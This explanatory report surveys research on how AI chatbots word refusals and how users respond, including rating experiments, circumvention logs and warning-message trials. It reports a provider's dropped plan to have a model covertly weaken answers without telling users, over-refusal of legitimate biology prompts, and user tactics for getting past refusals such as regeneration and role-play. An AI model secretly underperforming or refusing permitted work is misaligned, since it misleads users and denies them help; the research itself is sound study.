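# Whether AI refusals should explain themselves by harm, rules or legal consequences

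## What reasons can a refusal give, and which do models give today?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models, which are AI systems that write text in answer to what a user types. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or stalking. A refusal is a reply in which a model does not do what the user asked, whether or not it gives a reason. Part of the training consists of harmful requests paired with suitable replies, so developers shape how models word refusals as well as when they refuse.

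A model can refuse without giving a reason, describe who might get hurt, cite its provider's rules or warn about the law. How much this choice matters depends on whether the user then drops the idea, disguises the request and asks again, or goes ahead by other means.

### One request, four refusals

Suppose a user writes that a relationship has ended and asks how to get into the ex-partner's email account. A model could decline in any of these ways:

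| Kind of refusal | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
| Harm-based | "I can't help you get into that account. It would expose your ex-partner's private messages and whereabouts, and could put them in danger if they are trying to keep their distance." |
| Rule-based | "I can't help with this. My guidelines don't allow me to assist with getting into an account that belongs to someone else." |
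| Legal | "I can't help with this. Getting into another person's email without permission is a crime in many countries, and you could face prosecution." |

A model can refuse without giving a reason, or it can cite harm, rules or the law, and it withholds the same help in each case. A refusal without a reason leaves the user to guess why. When a model cites harm, it explains who the act could hurt and how. When it cites rules, it refers to the provider's policy or its own guidelines, and the user may learn nothing about the act itself. When it cites the law, it tells the user that the act is unlawful and that they could face consequences, though it could also give either piece of information alone. Deterrence relies on the second, since it means preventing an act through the expectation of being caught and punished.

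Actual refusals often mix different kinds of reasons. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the replies in a safety-training dataset into a refusal statement ("I'm unable to assist with that request") and a rationale, which may concern illegality, physical harm or ethical risk. When asked about blowing up a house, one of their trained models called the act illegal and dangerous, then described the injury and loss of life it could cause. A training example about counterfeit money was more purely legal. It named the crime and warned of severe penalties and a damaged reputation, but did not mention the people counterfeiting hurts.

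Moralising means judging the user or the request as wrong. Telling a user "It would expose your ex-partner's private messages" informs them about a harm, whereas "What you are asking for is a shameful invasion of privacy" passes judgement. A model can add such a judgement to any of the refusals in the table. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, a linguistic analysis of chatbot refusals, Zappavigna (2025) found that they tend to open apologetically and then instruct the user about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

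A provider can also tell the user less than a bare refusal does. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paragraph in the 319-page safety document for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It said the model would weaken its answers when it detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development, without the user knowing. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that Anthropic apologised and dropped the hidden version after protests from researchers and developers. Flagged requests would instead go visibly to an older model, and developers would receive a reason. Under the hidden version, users had no refusal to object to and no cue to rephrase the request or try elsewhere.

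### What a reason is supposed to change

One of the two outcomes at issue is circumvention, in which the user tries to get the refused content anyway by disguising the request or going to another model or source. In the email case, the user might claim to own the account, ask for a scene in a novel where a character breaks into an inbox, or put the same question to a different chatbot. Circumvention that moves to another tool or place is called displacement, and the first provider cannot see it. Repeat attempts on one service can therefore fall while the total number of attempts stays the same.

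The other outcome is later harmful behaviour, such as breaking into the account or putting tracking software on the ex-partner's phone. Whether a user gets around the refusal does not determine whether they do harm. Some people will coax an answer out of a chatbot for the satisfaction of it and never use it, while others will close the chat and guess the password.

Lower annoyance is different from both of these outcomes, though it is easier to measure because researchers can show people refusals and ask for ratings. A user can find a refusal polite and still carry out the plan, or resent a blunt warning and give up the plan because of it. Annoyance might still cause circumvention if it sends people to a more permissive service. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, examine this possibility with data from LMArena, where users compare two models'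 answers to the same prompt. They treat refusals as something that can affect which model people use and whether they make safe or risky requests. Such preferences are relevant to displacement across a market, but they do not show what a particular person did after a particular refusal.

Circumvention is hard to count because some people who try again are following the provider's advice. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises users whose requests the system has blocked to edit the message and retry, or to send it to a less capable model. Someone who follows that advice and adds honest context is not circumventing anything, but in a conversation log the retry may look much like an attempt to disguise the request.

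### Who reads the refusal

The same sentence reaches people in very different situations, and four are worth keeping apart.

The wrongly flagged user has a legitimate purpose that the model failed to recognise. The couple may have shared the email account for years, with the user's own tax papers in it. There can be many such users. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of leading models on biological research prompts, models refused 20% of the prompts written to be legitimate (845 of 4,226 trials), and three models refused more than half. Because researchers wrote these prompts for the test, the 20% is not the share of real users whom models wrongly turn away, but it does show that a refusal can be a poor sign of bad intent. Providers sometimes knowingly accept wrongful refusals. Anthropic's help page calls the Fable safeguards "intentionally broad", and in a post on its biology safeguards Anthropic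 defended the trade-off by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

How developers write refusals in the training data also affects how many users end up in this group. Kim and Kim fine-tuned small open models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, varying only the form of the refusals. They then asked harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?". In one such test, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a stock refusal phrase followed by a rationale answered 39% of the questions, while a version trained on rationales alone answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. They argue that the stock phrase teaches a model to react to alarming words, while a rationale ties the refusal to the content of the request. Although the finding is about how models behave rather than how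 readers react, it gives developers a reason to train on explanations regardless of how the explanations affect users.

The curious user has no plan. They may have read about a hacked celebrity and wondered how hacking works, or they may be testing the chatbot. There is little risk of later harm, but they may try many times to get around the refusal, because doing so can become the goal.

An undecided user is hurt or angry and has thought about reading the ex-partner's mail, but has not decided whether to do it. If giving a reason can prevent harm at all, it should be able to do so with this user. A legal reason may alert them to a consequence they had not considered, and a harm-based reason may lead them to consider the ex-partner's side.

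A determined user has decided to go ahead despite knowing the law and the harm, and a stalker may want the harm. Explaining the refusal then adds little, and it may help the user disguise the next request. For example, a refusal that mentions "an account that belongs to someone else" shows the user that they should claim to own the account next time. To deter organised attempts, Anthropic charges for refused requests in three categories, including biology. According to its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the charge is meant "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale".

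So the same message may affect users differently. A legal warning might stop an undecided user, while a determined user might ignore it and a wrongly flagged user might leave for another service because it treats them as a suspect. These are expectations rather than findings, but if they hold, an experiment could show an average effect near zero across all refused users even though the message helps with some and backfires with others. The average would also shift with the mix of users. A single request usually doesn't contain enough information for the model to identify which of the four kinds of user sent it.

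### The reasons models give

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count of what models write when they refuse. It draws on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do with words. Pragmatics treats a refusal as a threat to the "face" of the person who asked, the self-image they present to others, which speakers protect with apologies, hedges and excuses. The paper examines how far models do the same.

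The study used 200 harmful prompts. Of these, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. There were at least 10 prompts for each of the 14 harm categories in Llama Guard 3, Meta's content classifier, which include violent crimes, weapons, defamation, privacy and self-harm. Twelve models from six families responded to every prompt. Four of them were run both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode and counted as two models each, for a total of 16 models and 3,200 responses.

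The coding had three layers. The top layer recorded the action: full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance, judged by what the response delivered and not by what it announced. For non-compliant responses only, the middle layer recorded the reason, with four options:

- bare, with no substantive reason
- capacity-based, where the model claims that it is unable to do the task
- policy-based, where it refers to its rules, guidelines or programming
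- ethics-based, where it refers to harm, impropriety, coercion or illegality

The last layer recorded the form of the refusal, including whether it was explicit and whether it contained an apology, an expression of empathy, an alternative or a negative judgement of the request.

Two authors independently coded 100 responses. They agreed perfectly on action and reason, and almost perfectly on the features of form, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.953 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). They had developed the codebook over three pilot rounds, so outsiders might agree less. GPT-5.5 then coded all 3,200 responses. Its labels for the refusal reason matched the humans' final labels in 72 of 77 cases, a kappa of 0.860, and Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, gave similar results. The models' profiles also held up in new responses from 13 of them to a partly different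 set of prompts.

Models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partially in 4% and refused in their own words in 77%. Of those 2,461 refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% claimed the model was unable to comply.

Models differ in the reasons they give, which the overall figures don't show. This table leaves out the four reasoning variants, which mostly resembled their standard versions, and the rare claims of inability. Each figure is a percentage of that model's refusals.

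| Model | No reason | Policy | Ethical reason | Negative judgement | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 3 | 73 | 55 | 40 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 3 | 87 | 61 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 6 | 89 | 88 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3 | 89 | 78 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | 92 | 82 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 21 | 75 | 91 | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 | 13 | 77 | 78 | 25 |
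| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68 | 12 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 6 | 87 | 84 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 | 6 | 75 | 72 | 61 |

Three older models, GPT-4o and the two Llamas, account for 390 of the 567 bare refusals. Without them, the share of bare refusals falls to 9% and the share of ethical reasons rises to 84%, which better describes the newer models in the sample. The sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" made up 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals. Comparisons between models are approximate because each model's percentages are based on the prompts it refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 110 of the 200 prompts in its own words, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 183.

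A refusal can give an ethical reason without passing judgement. Li and colleagues code "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone" as ethics-based, and it reads as a plain statement of harm. They record a negative judgement only where the model explicitly presents the act or the intent behind it as wrong. Even by that narrower test, most models included a judgement in more than half of their refusals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 91%. Models also offered to help with another task in 55% of cases, and in 39% they went on to supply substitute content. In one sample reply from the codebook, which closely resembles the email example, the model declines to help hack into an account and gives steps for securing the user's own.

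Apologies have almost vanished from the refusals of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Models that the two companies released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. Among other companies' models, Qwen3-32B still apologised in 61% of refusals, while the Llama models never did. OpenAI's models became more judgemental as they apologised less, with negative judgement rising from 4% in GPT-4o to 61% in GPT-5.3. Anthropic's models have been strongly evaluative since Claude Opus 3, the company's earliest model in the study. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the companies intended the change or it was a side effect of training for other goals.

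A judgemental tone seems hardest to defend in refusals about self-harm. Models showed the most empathy and apologised the most in this category, but they still passed negative judgement in roughly 40% of refusals. The person at risk of later harm is the user, who may already feel shame, and Li and colleagues point out that British clinical guidance on self-harm calls for a non-judgemental attitude. The 40% figure is based on 15 prompts, and nobody measured how distressed readers reacted to the replies. Empathetic replies could also sound judgemental. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and urged the user to see a mental health professional about thoughts of harming others. This counts as empathy under the coding scheme, but the user could easily take it as an accusation.

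In the remaining 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the exchange and the user received no text from the model. The paper calls these refusals "maximally bare" and sets them aside. They have become more important since, because on the Claude Fable models, which are not among the paper's 16, separate automated classifiers check every request and can stop it before the model writes anything. According to the developer guide, a blocked request returns an empty reply, a category such as "cyber", and a line stating that the request "could enable cyber harm", which is a very short harm-based reason. For requests that could help build competing AI models, the guide instead refers to Anthropic's commercial terms, so the reason is a rule. Some refusals fit no category and carry no explanation. In the consumer apps, the user usually sees a notice that the conversation has switched to another model,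 and the new answer is labelled accordingly.

The 70% figure doesn't show how often models appeal to the law, because the codebook places illegality under ethics, together with harm and impropriety. The harm-based and the legal refusal of the email request would therefore receive the same label. Calling an act illegal can also count as a negative judgement. When a refusal gives several reasons, the codebook counts only the one nearest the refusal phrase, so a reply that cites the guidelines first and the victim two sentences later is coded as policy. The earlier *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) gave "Legal Compliance" its own category among 16 types of refusal, but left out "Ethical Considerations" because appeals to ethics appeared alongside so many of the others. Its categories describe what makes a request refusable, though, and a model can refuse an illegal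 request without mentioning the law. Separating harm from law would require recoding the same responses and counting every reason in each reply.

Li and colleagues also studied only what models wrote. They leave it to studies with real users to test whether a style of refusal affects trust, shame or the user's attempts to negotiate.

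## How do users react to refusals with and without reasons?

People dislike refusals, but somewhat less when the refusal includes a reason. This finding is broadly consistent across experiments that collect ratings. It is harder to establish what people do after a refusal, because the evidence comes from votes and conversation logs, where nobody controlled which reason the user saw.

### Ratings of refusals

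In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) had about 105 people rate four styles of denial. The baseline style was brief and gave no reason. The other three offered a factual explanation, an opinion about the request, or an alternative. One of their two studies covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests its policies restrict. Participants found the baseline the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the style that offered an alternative.

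Average reactions can hide large differences between people. *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and Zhu, 2026) tested factual, opinionated and diverting refusals on 22 creative writers who had asked for ordinary writing help. The opinionated refusal told them it was inappropriate to ask an AI for this. Reactions depended on the stage of the work, the writers' beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. Because the requests were harmless, the study concerns the writers' preferences more than safety.

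*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed ratings. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies to questions that looked innocent, with a short scenario supplying the motive. For example, one question asked for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. In the benign scenario, the participant was helping a relative who had deleted family messages by accident. In the malicious one, the participant wanted to expose private conversations on someone else's phone.

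GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance: a full answer, a refusal without a reason, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related information ("redirection", in the study's terms), and a general answer without the details that could do harm ("partial compliance"). The table shows how much each reply changed the ratings, on seven-point scales, compared with a full answer.

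| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

Adding an explanation to a direct refusal made up for more than half of the loss in transparency, but only about a fifth of the loss in satisfaction. The study did not separate types of explanation, so its results don't show whether a reason about harm would do better than one about rules or the law.

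Zheng and colleagues also conclude that participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a benign one, which would mean that refusals most annoy the people they are meant for. However, the paper's coefficients imply the opposite for refusals that openly decline. The conclusion rests only on the regression's terms for each combination of reply type and motive, which are mostly negative. The regression also has terms for reply type, for motive, and for whether the reply suited the motive. In this experiment a refusal always suited a malicious motive and never a benign one, so the last term duplicates information in the others, and the regression cannot divide the effect among them.

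Adding up all the terms for each group avoids the problem. Compared with benign users who received a full answer, users who received an explained refusal were about 3.2 points less satisfied if their motive was benign and 2.5 points less satisfied if it was malicious. For direct refusals the differences were 3.9 and 3.3 points, and for partial compliance both were about 1.6. Participants seem to have accepted an open refusal more easily when the scenario justified it. However, they were only playing someone with bad intentions, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in the role. Someone who really wants to read an ex-partner's messages may react differently.

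A further experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested whether reasons still help when refusals become frequent. It studied refusals made because the model lacked reliable information, not for safety. Its 599 participants each rated replies to 18 general questions. Some replies were correct and others contained deliberate errors. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusals gave either no reason or a short one, such as that the model had found conflicting information.

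When participants saw two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Reasons made no difference to how people rated the system overall. In an exploratory measure at the end, people who had seen reasons viewed AI refusals less negatively. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

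These effects may differ in size for safety refusals, because a safety refusal can imply that the user has bad intentions, while "I found conflicting information" does not. How often a user is refused could matter more. A biologist whose ordinary work triggers a safety filter several times a day may stop finding the same short reason helpful. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when refusals were repeated word for word, users escalated or stopped interacting.

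### Partial compliance as an alternative to a reason

In the ratings by Zheng and colleagues, partial compliance scored better than an explained refusal on every measure, and it more than halved the loss of satisfaction seen with a direct refusal. On this evidence, a developer who wants to annoy users less would do better to have the model give some general information than explain why it is withholding the rest.

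Part of that advantage may come from hiding the refusal. The replies in the study were deliberately vague and did not disclose that the model was holding anything back. Participants rated them only 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 3.39 points for an explained refusal. When redirecting, the model also gave related information but declined openly, and satisfaction was close to that for an explained refusal. Vague replies and redirections also differ in other ways, such as how closely they stick to the question, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of openness.

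Hiding a refusal could make users less likely to try to get around it, and Anthropic's abandoned plan to secretly weaken Claude Fable 5's answers might have had this effect. But a wrongly flagged user would not know to add context, and might rely on an incomplete answer, believing it was complete. The undecided user from the email example would get no reason to reconsider.

A model can say openly that it is complying only in part, for example by explaining how account recovery works in general and stating that it won't help with getting into someone else's account. Zheng and colleagues did not test that kind of response. Their questions were also mild (one was "How do vaccines work?"), so users often lost little by getting a general answer. A general answer is likely to satisfy people less when they are asking specifically for the dangerous details.

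Developers would have to train models to use partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues found uncommon in the nine models they tested. They suggest that training may be part of the reason. When they ran the same replies through six reward models, which score a model's replies during training, partial compliance often ranked lowest among the refusals. Several reward models ranked a direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. Such scores could push models away from the kind of refusal that users in the study preferred.

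### Votes between two models

Comparisons on Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, are somewhat closer to real use because people write their own prompts, then pick the better reply or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted all the replies into ordinary answers, ethical refusals, technical refusals and answers with a disclaimer.

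Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. After adjusting for the models involved, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21.

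Pasch sorted replies by why the model declined, which can differ from what it told the user, so the categories don't show that people punish a model for giving an ethical reason. "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking, counts as an ethical refusal even though it gives no reason. Legal, moral and harm-based reasons all fall into the ethical category too. The two categories also involve different requests. A technical refusal may concern today's gold price, which a model without live data cannot know, and users may forgive that more easily than a refusal from a model that could help.

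An increase of one standard deviation in length raised the win rate of ethical refusals by 9 percentage points, which Pasch takes as a sign that users value context, reasoning or alternatives. However, the same increase raised the win rate by almost 8 points across replies of all kinds, so much of the benefit could reflect a general preference for long replies. Refusals that stuck more closely to the subject of the prompt also had a higher win rate, but by less than 2 points.

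Voters were more lenient toward ethical refusals when the request was plainly harmful. These refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. They won 15% when the prompt was about illegal activity. This fits the recalculated ratings from Zheng and colleagues, in which people objected less to an open refusal when the motive justified it. But 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts the tool had not flagged, so most of these votes were on refusals that users could reasonably see as excessive.

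Votes don't measure what users would do after a refusal. The voter already has a second reply, often with the content that the refusing model withheld, so has little need to try again. Pasch also removed conversations with more than one turn, partly because they might contain attempts to get around a refusal. This made the votes easier to interpret but excluded the behaviour most relevant to circumvention.

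### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the logs of 15 models to examine whether users leave after a refusal. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so Kireyev adjusted for the prompts. For Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by an estimated 3 percentage points after this adjustment, compared with 21 points before it.

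The adjustment takes advantage of chance. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer an identical prompt in another. If nothing else separates the two conversations, the refusal is the likeliest cause of any difference in what the users do next. The method works as follows:

1. Take the user's first message and the model's first reply from each conversation. Keep those where the message has at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool.
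2. Have a language model label each reply as a refusal or not, and record whether the user sent another message.
3. Turn the user's message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, so that near-identical requests get near-identical numbers. Add the risk score.
4. Use these numbers to predict two things for each conversation: the chance *e* that the model would refuse, and the chance *m* that the user would continue after an answer.
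5. Compare what users actually did with *m*, and average the differences. Answered conversations get more weight the more their prompts resemble the ones that the model refused.

Let *T* be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, let *Y* be 1 if the user continued and 0 if not, and let *p* be the share of conversations with a refusal. The estimate is then:

effect = average of [*T*(*Y* − *m*) − (1 − *T*)(*Y* − *m*) × *e* / (1 − *e*)] / *p*

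The term with *T* compares what users did after a refusal with what they were predicted to do after an answer. The term with (1 − *T*) checks that prediction against what users did when they got an answer, and corrects for any error.

In Kireyev's worked example, a user asked GPT-4 Turbo for a story based on the Disney film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The same prompt appeared in ten conversations, and the model refused it in nine. In one of the nine, the user left after the refusal, although the predicted chance of continuing after an answer (*m*) was 29.3%. Dividing by the model's overall refusal rate of 16.32% gives this conversation a contribution of (0 − 0.293) / 0.1632, or about −1.80. In the tenth conversation, the model answered and the user also left. With *m* at 0.371 and the predicted chance of refusal (*e*) at 0.497, that conversation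 contributes +2.24. The contributions from all 36,410 conversations average −0.134, which means a refusal reduced the chance that the user continued by 13.4 percentage points.

Kireyev got reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. Seven showed a clear drop and six showed no detectable effect. The table shows some of these estimates. All rows except "general traffic" use conversations from a sample of only risky prompts.

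| Model | Change in users who continued (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

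The two GPT-4o rows come from the same version of the model, so the reaction depends partly on who the users are. The result for GPT-4.1 mini is less reassuring than it looks, because Kireyev's figures imply that only about 2% of those users would have continued even after an answer, so a refusal could hardly lower that rate.

The method assumes that the numbers in step 3 capture everything that affects both the refusal and what the user does next. A jailbreak phrase (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards) could break that assumption if the model reacts to it but the numbers don't capture it. In six of the 13 cases, a hidden factor like this could overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal. The conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025 and come from research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the percentages may not apply to today's consumer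 products.

Kireyev split refusals by length for two models, but not by the reason they gave. With the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals cut continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was a 14-point increase after short refusals and no change after long ones. The intervals are wide for both models, and long refusals may contain alternatives or apologies as well as reasons. Because the two models' results also point in opposite directions, it is important to know what the continuing users were doing.

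### Continuing may mean complying, clarifying or circumventing

The positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is not distinguishable from zero, but Kireyev traced it to users who kept pressing for the content. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty. An empty message makes the model generate another reply, and in a spot check the new reply frequently contained what the model had just refused to write. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request. When Kireyev also matched near-identical prompts directly, the increase was 7.0 points, but it shrank to 1.9 when each matched pair had to come from different users. Users may have kept trying because retrying after a short stock refusal took little effort.

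Users of the other models also often retried if they continued the conversation. A language model classified the next message from every user who continued after a refusal in the 13 cases. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, 20% used jailbreak tactics such as role-play, manipulation or threats, 10% changed the subject and 8% complained. After an ordinary answer, 6.5% of next messages used jailbreak tactics and 1% were complaints.

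Kireyev's counts add up to about 22,000 conversations with a refusal, and users continued only 14% of them afterward. The counts imply that users reworded or repeated their request after about 7% of refusals and made an obvious jailbreak attempt after about 2%.

Users who reword a refused request are not necessarily trying to get around the refusal. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question about why they were qualified for a job in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that, as a language model, it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how they could answer the question and got a usable outline. In a log, this rewording looks much like a false claim to own the ex-partner's email account.

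A user's silence is just as hard to interpret. They may have dropped the idea, asked another chatbot or opened a new chat. In one example from Kireyev, a user submitted the same jailbreak prompt in two conversations, left the one where GPT-3.5 Turbo refused and continued the one where it answered. Kireyev's method counts the refused conversation as a departure. Such cases may be common, since 93% of the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo conversations came from IP addresses that appeared more than once. If fewer people continued after a legal warning, researchers could not tell from the log alone whether the warning had deterred them or they had gone elsewhere.

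None of these studies randomly assigned users to see harm-based, rule-based or legal reasons and then counted how often they tried again. No other study published by late 2026 appears to have done so either. Zheng and colleagues controlled whether people saw a reason, but grouped all reasons together and asked for opinions. Kireyev observed what people did next, but would have to adapt the method to compare kinds of reason. No one followed users after the chat to find out whether they went on to do harm.

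## Do warnings about the law stop people online?

Legal warnings stop some people online. In the closest existing test, 73% of people who clicked on an advert for a pornography site tried to enter it when they saw no warning, compared with 48% of those who read that the material might be illegal. It is much less clear that the mention of the law stopped them, because messages about other things also deterred people, and one that only offered help worked at least as well. None of these trials involved a chatbot that had refused a request.

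### How a warning can deter

Deterrence theory holds that people weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment they expect. Punishment deters more when it is more certain, more severe and faster. In the simplest version, a person commits the offence if

*B* > *p* × *S*

where *B* is the benefit, *p* is the chance of punishment as the person sees it, and *S* is how bad the punishment would be for them. A punishment that is years away counts for less, so delay lowers *S*.

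In this formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity, but people don't seem to treat the two alike. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed the research on deterrence, concludes that the likelihood of getting caught matters much more than the severity of the sentence. A long sentence means little to someone who doesn't expect to face it, and few people know the exact penalties. Getting caught also has consequences before any sentence, such as arrest and shame.

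Both *p* and *S* are beliefs, so a message can change them even if policing stays the same. Someone who thinks they are anonymous online may sharply raise *p* after reading that police can trace them.

A legal warning can also work without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, by telling people who don't know that something is illegal and so taking away an excuse. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, Bailey, Allen and colleagues (2022) interviewed men whom police had investigated for viewing indecent images of children. A quarter of the 20 men in the analysis had carried on viewing certain images because they did not understand that the images were illegal. One had assumed that nobody would allow the images on screen if there were much wrong with them.

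Five of the men chose how to look for images partly by how likely they thought each method was to get them caught. For this reason, one avoided sites that charged money. The perceived risk led these men to use methods they thought safer rather than to stop looking, an effect known as displacement. The men had all come to the attention of the police, so the interviews don't cover anyone whom the risk had put off altogether.

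### The decoy pornography site

In *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues came closest to comparing harm-based and legal reasons. They wanted to know whether warnings could dissuade people from looking for child sexual abuse material. For legal and ethical reasons, their stand-in was "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger.

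The researchers set up a working fitness website and advertised it to young Australian men on social media. The site carried an advert for a fake pornography site called Just Barely Legal. Software randomly assigned the 419 people who clicked on the advert to five groups. One group went straight to that site's landing page. The other four first saw a warning that filled the screen until they dismissed it. Anyone who then clicked "enter" on the landing page got a notice about routine maintenance. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers.

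CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of evaluated crime programmes, records the wording. All four warnings began by telling readers that the site showed "females who are just above legal age, but may look younger". They then continued in one of these ways:

- **Harm to viewers** (74 people): health professionals believe the material may lead users to become sexually aroused by children.
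- **Harm to victims** (65 people): health professionals believe the people shown may suffer long-term distress.
- **Police tracing** (81 people): "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users."
- **Illegality** (99 people): viewing the material "may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest".

Of the 100 people who saw no warning, 73 tried to enter, compared with 51% of those who saw the tracing warning and 48% of those who saw the illegality warning. The two harm warnings were less effective, with 62% trying to enter after one and somewhere between 51% and 62% after the other.

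Prichard and colleagues express these effects as odds ratios. The odds of turning back are the number of people who turned back divided by the number who tried to enter. For the illegality warning, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Without a warning, 27 people turned back and 73 tried to enter, so the odds were 27 / 73 = 0.370.
2. With the warning, 52 turned back and 47 tried to enter, so the odds were 52 / 47 = 1.106.
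3. The odds ratio is 1.106 / 0.370 = 2.99.

For the tracing warning, 40 people turned back and 41 tried to enter, which gives an odds ratio of 2.64. (These counts are worked out from the published percentages and ratios.) The odds ratio of 2.99 corresponds to a rise from 27% to about 52% in the share of people who turned back, so they were a little less than twice as likely to do so, not three times.

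The warning that entering might be illegal stopped about a third of the people who would otherwise have tried to enter, while the rest read it and clicked anyway.

### Did the legal warnings beat the harm warnings?

The legal warnings had better results than the harm warnings, but the trial doesn't establish that they work better. The researchers tested each warning only against no warning. Their figures allow a rough comparison between warnings, and the comparison most favourable to the law is between the stronger legal warning and the weaker harm warning. About 52% turned back after the legal warning and 38% after the harm warning. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about zero to 30 percentage points, so the true difference could be large or nothing. Picking the best and worst of four warnings after seeing the results also exaggerates the gap.

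The legal warnings clearly beat no warning and the weaker harm warning did not, but this doesn't show that warning about the law works better. With the weaker harm warning, 38% of people turned back, compared with 27% of those who saw no warning. The groups, of 65 to 99 people, were too small to show whether that warning had no effect or nearly as much effect as the legal ones.

The harm warnings were also poor examples of a harm-based reason. One was about harm to the reader's own mind, and the other was about distress that adult performers in lawful videos might feel, without giving details. A refusal in the email example could be much more specific about the harm to an ex-partner who is trying to keep their distance.

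We also can't learn much from the trial about which part of deterrence matters. The tracing warning was about the certainty of being caught, while the illegality warning was about the act being illegal and possibly leading to arrest. If certainty matters most, the tracing warning should have worked better, but the two worked almost equally well. Readers may have taken the word "arrest" to mean that police were watching, in which case both warnings raised the same fear.

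### An offer of help worked about as well

In a later paper, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), the team reported on messages that contained no threat. Some people on the way to the same decoy site read "Concerned about your porn use? Visit mensline.org.au for support". Others saw the text about police tracing with a picture of an arrest.

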